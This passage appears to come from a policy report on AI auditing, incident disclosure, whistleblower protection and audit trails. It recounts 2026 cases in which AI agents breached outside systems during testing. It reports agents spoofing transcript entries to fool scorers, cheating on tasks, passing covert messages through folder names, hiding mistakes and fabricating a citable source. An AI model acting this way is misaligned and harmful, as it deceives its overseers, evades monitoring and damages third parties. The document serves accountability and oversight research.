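After reporting on the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted their account. They stood by their findings. But evaluators who want to be useful in future have a motive to avoid embarrassing the company, even if nobody pays them.

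Payment adds a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic named Accenture, a consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but it still has an incentive to keep it. In a September open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the lab.

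A similar concern applies to Goodfire, which OpenAI had reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's new role looked much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire might help OpenAI find faults, but the public should give its findings less weight as an independent check.

Transluce and METR avoid some of this conflict of interest by refusing payment from the labs. Donations can fund a few non-profits, but probably not regular audits of every large developer. A levy on the whole industry would let someone other than the audited lab choose and pay the auditor. The lab could then no longer reward a friendly auditor, but it would still control the auditor's access unless a law required it to cooperate.

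Professional reputation could also discourage auditors from being too lenient. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cites financial accounting, where companies prefer to hire credible auditors. Reputation is a weaker safeguard in AI, because outsiders can rarely tell a careful audit from a careless one when the evidence is confidential. According to the 2020 report, auditors could also be licensed after standard training, but one licence was unlikely to cover so many methods and applications, and narrower licences might work better. A licence would help with independence only if an outside authority could revoke it.

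The labs worry that evaluators might take valuable secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams and stopping evaluators from working at two labs at once. Attackers might also steal information from an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March, and in May had tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that it had accidentally exposed. METR believed the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

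Evaluators can reduce this risk by working at the lab, on its devices. But the lab may then be able to see what they are investigating, and an employee who wants to raise a concern might not do so with a colleague in the room. The evaluators' open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, calls for broad access, control over findings, and protection from retaliation. Private interviews, which METR proposed in October, would protect employees better without any files leaving the building.

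### Regulatory markets and audit laws

Governments could take some of these decisions away from the labs. In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a "regulatory market" for AI, and the 2020 report took up the idea. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a certain level of safety in an industry, and private bodies would compete to design and carry out the detailed oversight needed to achieve them. The government wouldn't have to write technical rules that soon went out of date, and successful oversight bodies would earn an income.

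Competition could also attract business to the most lenient body. A regulatory market therefore needs a government that can check the results and exclude bodies that fail. The 2020 report described private auditing as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute.

Two bills in California's 2025–26 legislative session covered different parts of this idea. SB 813, as first introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some legal protection in lawsuits over harm. This resembles a regulatory market, but certification would have been voluntary, so a company with poor safety practices could have stayed out. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, but it would not have required any developer to undergo an audit.

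Illinois's SB 315 goes further on that point by providing for annual audits from 2028. A fixed schedule prevents companies from waiting for a favourable moment to invite an auditor. Annual audits could still miss a great deal, since labs may train and use several new models internally within a year. If companies choose and pay their auditors, the law will not remove the conflicts of interest in the voluntary arrangements.

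In late September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that Trump has called "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could probably satisfy it by hiring an evaluator for a narrow task and publishing very little, so it matters whether OpenAI measures its programme against the accord or against Altman's promise.

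### AVERI's levels of assurance

Brundage's institute wants audit reports to state how much confidence the audit can support. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which rate the strength of the audit, not the safety of the company. An audit at any level could therefore find serious problems or none.

The lowest level, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on what the company provides. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access and take less on trust. At AAL-4, they would check continuously and could detect deliberate deception by the company, which could make audits strong enough to support agreements between countries. AVERI recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for companies developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those companies.

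AVERI also wants auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its security, internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. By that standard, most of the work described here has been narrow. Transluce will spend six weeks examining one set of tests. METR saw far more at Anthropic, but its November study covered the pace of research, not other areas such as how well Anthropic protects its models from theft.

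A label such as AAL-1 would make it harder for a company to present a brief, restricted review as a full audit. It would not by itself give auditors better access, and it could mislead readers if companies or their chosen auditors awarded the levels themselves. The levels would be more useful in a law like Illinois's, where legislators could specify the level each annual audit must reach.

### Verdict on auditing

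**The verdict on the 2020 recommendation is "not done".** No coalition had announced a task force by the end of 2025, and one broad enough to match the recommendation would have been hard to keep private. Neither the US consortium, which worked on testing AI systems, nor AVERI, which began its work on audits after the cut-off, fulfils the recommendation. The verdict is not specific to any lab because the recommendation was for a coalition, although OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could have led the effort to form one.

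OpenAI and Anthropic had already gone beyond researching audits. Both had let outsiders evaluate their models, and Anthropic had let METR review one of its risk reports. Their embedded evaluators in 2026 are a bigger step, but the companies still negotiate each evaluator's access and publication rights themselves, which is the problem the task force was meant to study.

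## Sharing incidents and protecting staff who raise concerns

Outside evaluators can examine a company only while it gives them access. Otherwise, the public usually learns about failures from the company, its employees or the victims. The 2020 report called for companies to disclose more incidents and for employees to be able to raise concerns safely.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* says companies keep quiet about failures because the one that admits to an incident gets the bad publicity, while everyone benefits from the lesson. It counts near misses as incidents. It also recommends that developers use shared databases as these mature, and publish a routine disclosure procedure instead of deciding case by case.

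### What a reporting system needs

The 2020 report listed five things that companies would need in order to share incidents that were not yet public.

| What the report listed | What existed by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Protection from undue reputational harm, for example through anonymised reports | Very little. A California law provides for anonymised summaries, but only from 2027 |
| A trusted neutral body that collects private information under non-disclosure agreements and anonymises it | No publicly known body with this role |
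| An online platform with secure storage for private incidents and a way to submit new ones | Partly. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions, but it is a public collection |
| Channels to publicise the database | Yes |
| Researchers who look for patterns in the incidents | Partly, and mainly for cases already in the news |

The Partnership on AI was already building the AI Incident Database when the 2020 report appeared. Volunteers and contractors filled the pilot version with publicly known cases. Anyone can now suggest a case, but most entries still rely on news reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor. One of its entries, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-generated summary of events that Anthropic had made public a month earlier. Such databases make incidents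 easier to find and compare, but they cannot include incidents that everyone involved has kept secret.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had agreed to share non-public information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. This is the kind of collaborative channel the 2020 report recommended. But the Forum is the companies' own industry body, so it isn't a neutral third party. Outsiders also can't tell how much the members share or whether they include their own mistakes.

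*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts at the governor's request, suggested that a shared system for sending outside researchers' findings to every affected developer could also carry incident reports.

### Threat reports and the companies' own failures

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on people who misuse their models. OpenAI began in February 2024 with a report on accounts linked to state-backed hackers. Google reported in January 2025 on how government-backed groups had used Gemini, and Anthropic started its series that year. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

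Other developers and potential victims can learn a lot from these reports. But the company risks little by publishing them, because the wrongdoer is a customer and the company has usually closed the account. The spying campaign was partly a failure of Anthropic's own safeguards, since the attackers got Claude to do work it should have refused. Threat reports rarely cover failures in which no customer did anything wrong.

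The companies have written about those failures elsewhere, usually after users had noticed them. In February 2024 Google explained why Gemini had produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. In May 2025 OpenAI explained how an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, and admitted releasing it even though some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. That September Anthropic described three technical faults that had made Claude's answers worse.

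Outsiders had much less chance of noticing what an OpenAI model did in an October 2025 test. When it could not find the information it needed, it put a file online and then tried to cite that file as a source. OpenAI disclosed this eleven months later, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### Four incidents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into outsiders' computer systems during training or testing, though nobody had told them to attack a real organisation. In four of these cases, the public record shows roughly when the company, those affected and the public each found out.

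| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | OpenAI: Medicare portal | Anthropic: three organisations | Google: three companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April | May |
| Company knew | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July | End of July |
| Notice to those affected | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July | July |
| Company or government disclosure | 21 July | By 24 September | 30 July | 18 September |
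| Event to notice | 9 days | 84 days | At least 88 days for the earliest | One to three months |
| Knowledge to notice | Same day | At least 29 days | 3 days | Unclear |
| Knowledge to disclosure | 1 day | About six weeks | 6 days | About seven weeks |
| Who made it public first | Hugging Face, on 16 July | Australia's prime minister | Anthropic | The *Wall Street Journal* |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced the attack without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI realised the two companies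 were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but it had missed earlier warnings. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have been able to. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, yet cybersecurity testing resumed two days later. By the 2020 definition, OpenAI had an incident to share in May, well before Hugging Face was affected in July.

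OpenAI's first account was also thin. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the two companies' updates at the end of July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 38-page technical report, in which it gave a detailed timeline and acknowledged that training had sometimes rewarded the models for cheating. This is much closer to the case studies proposed in the 2020 report, although Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found matters that OpenAI had not disclosed.

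OpenAI took much longer to report that one of its agents had got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, which the government agency Services Australia runs. The agent had been researching medical spending. OpenAI discovered the access in August while reviewing the logs of billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September. It said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in parliament, dates the access to the early morning of 19 June in Australia. The delay was therefore 83 days, using Australian dates for both events. The usual figure of 84 days combines an American date with an Australian one.

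According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The explanation is weak because OpenAI had already shown it could act faster: in July, it told the maker of the internal service about a flaw in the software one day after discovering the takeover. A short warning in August would have let Services Australia start repairs while OpenAI kept investigating.

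The government also caused delays. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone there dealt with the message. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. OpenAI is therefore responsible for the wait until 10 September, but its responsibility for the following two weeks is unclear.

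Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking for incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began its review on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. It checked 141,006 test runs, found all three incidents by the next day and wrote to the affected organisations the following Monday, though it had still not reached one of them when it published. None of the organisations it reached had noticed anything. But the earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about as long as the Australian government went without hearing from OpenAI.

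Anthropic's review is good evidence for the 2020 report's main argument. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic, a competitor, a reason to check its own records, and the check uncovered harm that neither Anthropic nor the victims had known about. Anthropic then encouraged other labs to do the same.

Irregular, the security firm that ran the tests, told Google at the end of July that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May. Google did not publish this, and confirmed it only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Irregular had already told the three companies in July, and Google said it had made sure they knew, as BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* reported.

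Google argued that the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they caused no harm and the model stopped each time it realised the systems were real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, but a company that offers a bounty has invited people to test its systems, and these three had not. The absence of harm is a better argument, but the 2020 definition also covers near misses. Irregular had also been involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Because Google stayed silent, the public did not learn that a fourth developer had the same problem.

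Press reports and outside researchers forced OpenAI to acknowledge other episodes. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* that OpenAI officials had known about the posts and chosen not to disclose them. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after others had made it public.

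### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the kind of routine procedure that the 2020 report had recommended. It came with six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour by models, including cases in which a model hid its mistakes from users. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams then assess it.

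OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, more complex cases have no fixed deadline, including those that affect someone outside the company, for which OpenAI promises only an initial notice "as soon as possible". This may explain why the six reports left out the Medicare access, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* noted. OpenAI has good reasons to hold back technical details until the victim has repaired its systems, but the victim needs a warning at once. OpenAI could set a strict deadline for that warning without setting one for publication.

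OpenAI said the six reports were not a full account of known cases and that nobody should use them to estimate how often its models misbehave. Regular publication will still let outsiders see whether OpenAI keeps to its own timetable, though they will not know how many cases it chose to leave out.

### Reporting duties in California and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes part of that decision away from companies. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

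The Hugging Face attack might fall under that last category, since the agents got around OpenAI's controls and sometimes tried to hide their cheating. The Medicare access and the Gemini intrusions fit that category much less easily. Reports to the state are confidential, so the public cannot see which incidents companies judged serious enough to report. From 2027 the emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary each year, which would provide some of what the 2020 report proposed that a neutral body provide.

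In the EU, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed requires them to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that these rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack. The EU's duties generally apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and OpenAI used this one only internally and never meant to release it. This gap is serious because labs use unreleased models so much internally.

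### What employees could say

If the law does not require a company to report an incident and the company would rather not, the public may depend on an employee to disclose it. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues asked how well whistleblower protections had worked in other fields and whether they could help prevent misuse of AI.

In at least 90% of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblower worked for the organisation responsible for the wrongdoing, and at least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to act at least partly for moral reasons. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Only 13% sought anonymity, although people who stay anonymous are probably less likely to appear in a case study. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law article that discusses the 2018 question, notes that most American whistleblower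 statutes penalise employers who retaliate, for example by making them reinstate the employee and pay damages. The case studies suggest that such remedies often come too late to prevent the retaliation.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* went further than the 2018 report. It argued that employees can help identify unsafe practices if they know what their company is doing, feel comfortable raising concerns, and have managers who take them seriously. It added that revelations about engineering and management at Boeing showed how urgent this was.

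In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth far more than their salaries. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause embarrassed him. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from the ban on criticism, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them. OpenAI had announced an anonymous hotline for staff two months before the report, but that does little to protect someone who could lose their shares by speaking out after they leave.

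In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

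The request to protect public disclosure is the most contentious. A company cannot easily let every employee decide when to reveal its secrets, and some of those secrets could help criminals. But if every permitted channel leads back to the company's own managers, they can ignore the warning. An independent body that could receive confidential information would address much of both concerns, and it resembles the neutral third party that the 2020 report proposed for incidents.

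### Policies and legal protection since 2024

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July of that year, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements banned criticism, and said it would not enforce those bans against people who raised safety concerns. In October it added a commitment to its safety policy not to use such clauses in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. It also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Google's public code of conduct forbids retaliation against employees who report problems, but it covers the whole company and contains little about the risks of advanced AI. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was still the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

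SB 53 now requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel and to update them monthly on any investigation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had described whom to protect as an important choice, and the legislature covered only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects them only when they go to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. These provisions don't protect an engineer on another team who notices something alarming, or a safety researcher who talks to a journalist. The law also doesn't require companies to publish their full whistleblowing policies.

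The warnings before the Hugging Face attack also show that staff can raise concerns freely and still achieve nothing if there are no clear rules for escalating and acting on them. Nobody has reported that OpenAI silenced the team that noticed agents on the internet in May. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand the significance of how the agents were communicating. The company promises clearer rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who decides what to do.

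### Verdicts on incidents and staff concerns

**OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each partly carried out the recommendation on sharing incidents by the end of 2025.** All three published more about incidents than they had in 2020 and were part of the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement. But most of what they published concerned misuse by customers, and there is no public evidence that they used the Forum to share their own failures. OpenAI's record would look better if its 2026 procedure were counted, and Google's would look worse if its handling of the Gemini intrusions were counted.

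**On safe channels for staff, OpenAI and Anthropic are rated "done in part" and Google is rated "cannot be told."** There is no formal recommendation on this subject, so the standard is the 2020 report's description of safe channels and managers who take concerns seriously. OpenAI published a full policy, but only after journalists had exposed its exit agreements. Anthropic made specific public commitments. Google had general rules against retaliation, but the public record does not show how well they worked for employees worried about its AI.

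## Audit trails

After an incident, investigators can reconstruct what an AI system did only if someone kept records. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* compared these records to those of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which stores several types of data every second.

Functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508 cover development as well as operation, while a flight recorder covers only operation. According to the 2020 report, software audit trails often have to document how the safety requirements for the whole system lead to those for its software, and then to the design and the tests. If a driverless car must stop for pedestrians, for example, an inspector could follow that requirement through to the test of the braking software and see whether anyone had dropped it along the way.

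In 2020 AI developers could already record code changes, training runs and everything a model produced. They had no agreed rules on which records to keep, how complete to make them or how to protect them from tampering. The report therefore recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry to develop audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI. It added that the standards should be free for anyone to read, because standards bodies often sell them.

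### Logging law and unfinished standards

The EU required logging by law before the standards for it were ready. Article 12 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This category includes many systems used in hiring, credit, education and policing, as well as safety components in some products. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months under Article 19, and organisations that use the systems must do the same under Article 26. Six months is fairly short, since a rejected job applicant who sues a year later might find the records gone.

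Article 12 lists the minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the law gives the purposes of the logs, such as spotting risks, but not their contents. A detailed standard would therefore greatly affect what companies record.

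Standards bodies are drafting two standards that cover logging. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, began as an international project in March 2024, and national bodies finished voting on a full draft in February 2026. The European committee responsible for AI standards wrote its own draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part covers logging. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that both support Article 12 of the EU AI Act and that neither was final in June 2026. By then the international text had reached its final draft, while the European one was still at public enquiry.

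The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most uses. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, according to the National Law Review. An official listing for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 gave a publication date of 14 June 2027. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months to apply the final text before the first deadline.

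It is unclear whether staff of OpenAI or Google helped write either standard. An EU-funded programme that supports standards experts names two people involved in the ISO/IEC project, James Davenport and Marzia Bolpagni, and links neither to an AI lab. But committees rarely publish full lists of participants, so the labs may have taken part without any public record of it.

The German standards body, DIN, sells the international draft from €76.70 and its own bilingual edition, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), from €105.20. A large AI company would hardly notice the cost, but a journalist or small charity might, especially if they needed several standards to understand one system.

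The logging duties, like the EU's incident-reporting rules, will probably not cover much of what happens inside a lab, because the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market.

### DeepMind's Verifiable Data Audit

In March 2017 DeepMind proposed a more ambitious log, for hospital data. Its health division ran Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses to patients with possible kidney injury. *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, 2017) announced a system that would let hospitals check what DeepMind did with patients' records. Mustafa Suleyman was a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ben Laurie later coauthored the 2020 report while at Google. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that a London hospital trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind patients' details to test the app.

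Each time DeepMind's software used a piece of data, it would add an entry to a log stating which data it had used and why. For example, an entry might record that the software had checked a blood test against the national formula for detecting kidney injury. Nobody would be able to delete or alter an entry undetected.

The protection came from a Merkle tree, which Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains. The software turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. It then hashes these codes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the "tree head", summarises the whole log. Changing one old record changes every hash above it, including the tree head. A hospital that had kept an earlier tree head could therefore test whether DeepMind had since rewritten anything.

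The log resembles a blockchain, but Suleyman and Laurie saw no need for a resource-intensive system of agreement among many participants, because hospitals could do the checking. Hospital staff would be able to search the log in real time and set alarms for unusual uses. Patients' groups might eventually get access too, but they would need summaries that did not reveal anyone's medical details.

The hardest problem was showing that the log was complete, because hashes can show that nobody has changed the entries but not that every use of the data produced one. Suleyman and Laurie called this the requirement for "no blind spots". They expected that meeting it would take mathematical proofs about the software and expert audits of the code and the data centre.

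DeepMind Health (2017) promised to take the first steps later that year, including launching a log of every access to stored patient data by people or machines. In June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) published a self-assessment in which the company still described the technology as under development. The 2020 report, which Laurie coauthored, called it a proposed project. The public record does not show whether any hospital ever used it.

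The lack of a suitable log was probably not the obstacle. DeepMind planned to use Trillian, an open-source program that also supports public logs of the certificates used to verify websites' identities. In *Improving the auditability of access to data requests* (Bentham's Gaze, 2018), academics described a similar system for recording requests for personal data, and they built one version with Trillian. Certificate Transparency's *General transparency* warns, however, that people often put everything in a log without deciding who will verify it. DeepMind had decided that its hospital partners would verify its log.

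### What the labs' own records can miss

AI labs keep a huge number of records. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched records of millions of attempts its models had made at training and evaluation tasks, according to its technical report. But large archives can have gaps that nobody notices.

In February 2026 OpenAI lost some entries from the audit logs it provides to business customers. It had moved part of its service without setting a necessary option, so the new service dropped the entries. OpenAI (2026) said it had no alert for a fall in the number of entries, and that another fault had disrupted its monitoring. It discovered the problem when a customer complained. A Merkle tree would not have helped, because it protects only the entries added to it.

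Records of training can also explain how a model came to behave as it does. In its review after the attack, OpenAI found that one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw to copy the hidden answer, and the training process rewarded it. According to OpenAI's technical report, such cheating had increased over the training runs behind the attack. An audit trail should preserve this sort of development history, but outsiders have only OpenAI's summary of it.

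### The records of the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the attack gives the most detailed public account of a lab's records of its agents. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI and described their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' improvised message board, which contained more than 70,000 separate messages and files. It also provided about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and reasoning. The first set of about 285 was too narrow because OpenAI had selected transcripts that contained signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later searched for agents that had used the message board and added nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates. Without that second set, the investigators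 would have known much less about agents that used the board but did not obviously take part in the attack.

METR had set out in July what a thorough outside investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators got some of what METR described.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
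| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Unredacted transcripts covering a little over 90% of activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were outside the agreed scope |

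*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* relied on datasets that the investigators had to request from OpenAI individually, since they could not search its systems directly. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and for commercial reasons it limited exact quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators said that, apart from cases they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One commenter on the report's LessWrong copy still found the terms too restrictive and wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get.

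The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover them all with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated the rest and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Many transcripts had also lost some activity when the system reset an agent's working environment.

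Other records were unreliable because the agents had tampered with them to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly thought would read their transcripts. Some learned to replace part of the system that carried out their commands, so that the transcript recorded one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries of this kind. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out more skilful deception.

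OpenAI states in its technical report that no observed attempt to manipulate records of the agents' actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the findings of Wijk and colleagues, who found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. OpenAI may have meant different logs or runs, but it did not explain the discrepancy. Outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing where each record came from and whether an agent could have accessed it before they did.

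OpenAI copied the message board's contents on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy significantly, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had regularly sent tree heads (hashes of the whole log) to an outside body, as DeepMind had proposed for hospitals, investigators could have checked for changes to older entries.

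Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The model made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice, and some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. OpenAI has since promised consistent monitoring across its research systems, including extra sensors on individual machines. The monitoring should produce better evidence, but people will still need a way to search it without relying on an AI system's summary.

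### A log that could test an agent's scope

An invented example shows what an outsider would need to see to check a company's claim against a single action. Suppose the company claims that "this agent stayed within its authorised scope". The agent's task was to test one program. It was allowed to download software packages from an internal store, but not to use the internet or contact other agents.

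| Field | Example | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, fixed before the run | Test program A; download packages; no internet or contact with other agents | Whether the company changed the limits afterwards |
| Agent and its own credential | Agent 417 | Who acted |
| Time and sequence number | 14:03:22, action 212 | The order of events and any missing entries |
| Instructions received | Original task; note from agent 388 | Whether something redirected the agent |
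| Command in the transcript | Download package B | What the agent appeared to do |
| Command that ran, recorded beyond the agent's reach | Create a folder named "NEED_HELP_WITH_A" | Whether the transcript is accurate |
| Destination | Internal package store | Which system the agent reached |
| Access decision | Allowed | Whether the controls worked |
| Tree head, held by the outsider | Updated every minute | Whether anyone later altered the log |

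Agent 417 broke its limits, even though it contacted only a permitted system and the access controls allowed the action. OpenAI's agents did something very similar in July when they used folder names in a package store to pass messages. Their behaviour would have looked acceptable in a log that listed only destinations and access decisions. The agents also shared one credential for the store, so a record of the credential's use would not have shown which agent used it.

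One such entry is enough to disprove the company's claim. Supporting the claim is harder, because the outsider also needs evidence that the agent took no actions missing from the log. Network records and records from other organisations could help. For instance, during its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's package store, which helped connect the attack to OpenAI.

### Verdict on audit trails

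**The verdict is "done by others", though only narrowly.** By the end of 2025, the EU had adopted logging requirements, and standards bodies had circulated a full draft of more detailed ones. This counts because the recommendation was to develop requirements, with no deadline for finishing them. The separate request for free standards had not been met, since readers had to pay even for the draft. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic get no credit because there is no public evidence that they helped produce the requirements or the draft.

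## Interpretability, privacy tools and secure hardware

Logs can show what an AI system did but not why, and they may contain private data that a company can't hand to an inspector. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* made three recommendations relevant to these problems: research into interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings), tools that protect the data and models used in machine learning, and security features on AI chips.

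Companies have done a great deal of work in all three fields since 2020. But the report recommended that work to help outsiders check companies' claims, and a lab can publish many papers on interpretability or privacy without giving them a way to do so.

### Interpretability research at the three labs

The 2020 report predicted that interpretability would become a key part of audits in sensitive fields such as healthcare. It said a good explanation must let the user understand how the model reaches its predictions and must accurately reflect what the model does. A clear but wrong explanation could make people trust a system they shouldn't.

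The numbers inside a language model rarely correspond to one idea each. Researchers often separate the ideas with a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. A feature that responds to scam emails, for example, probably represents something like online fraud.

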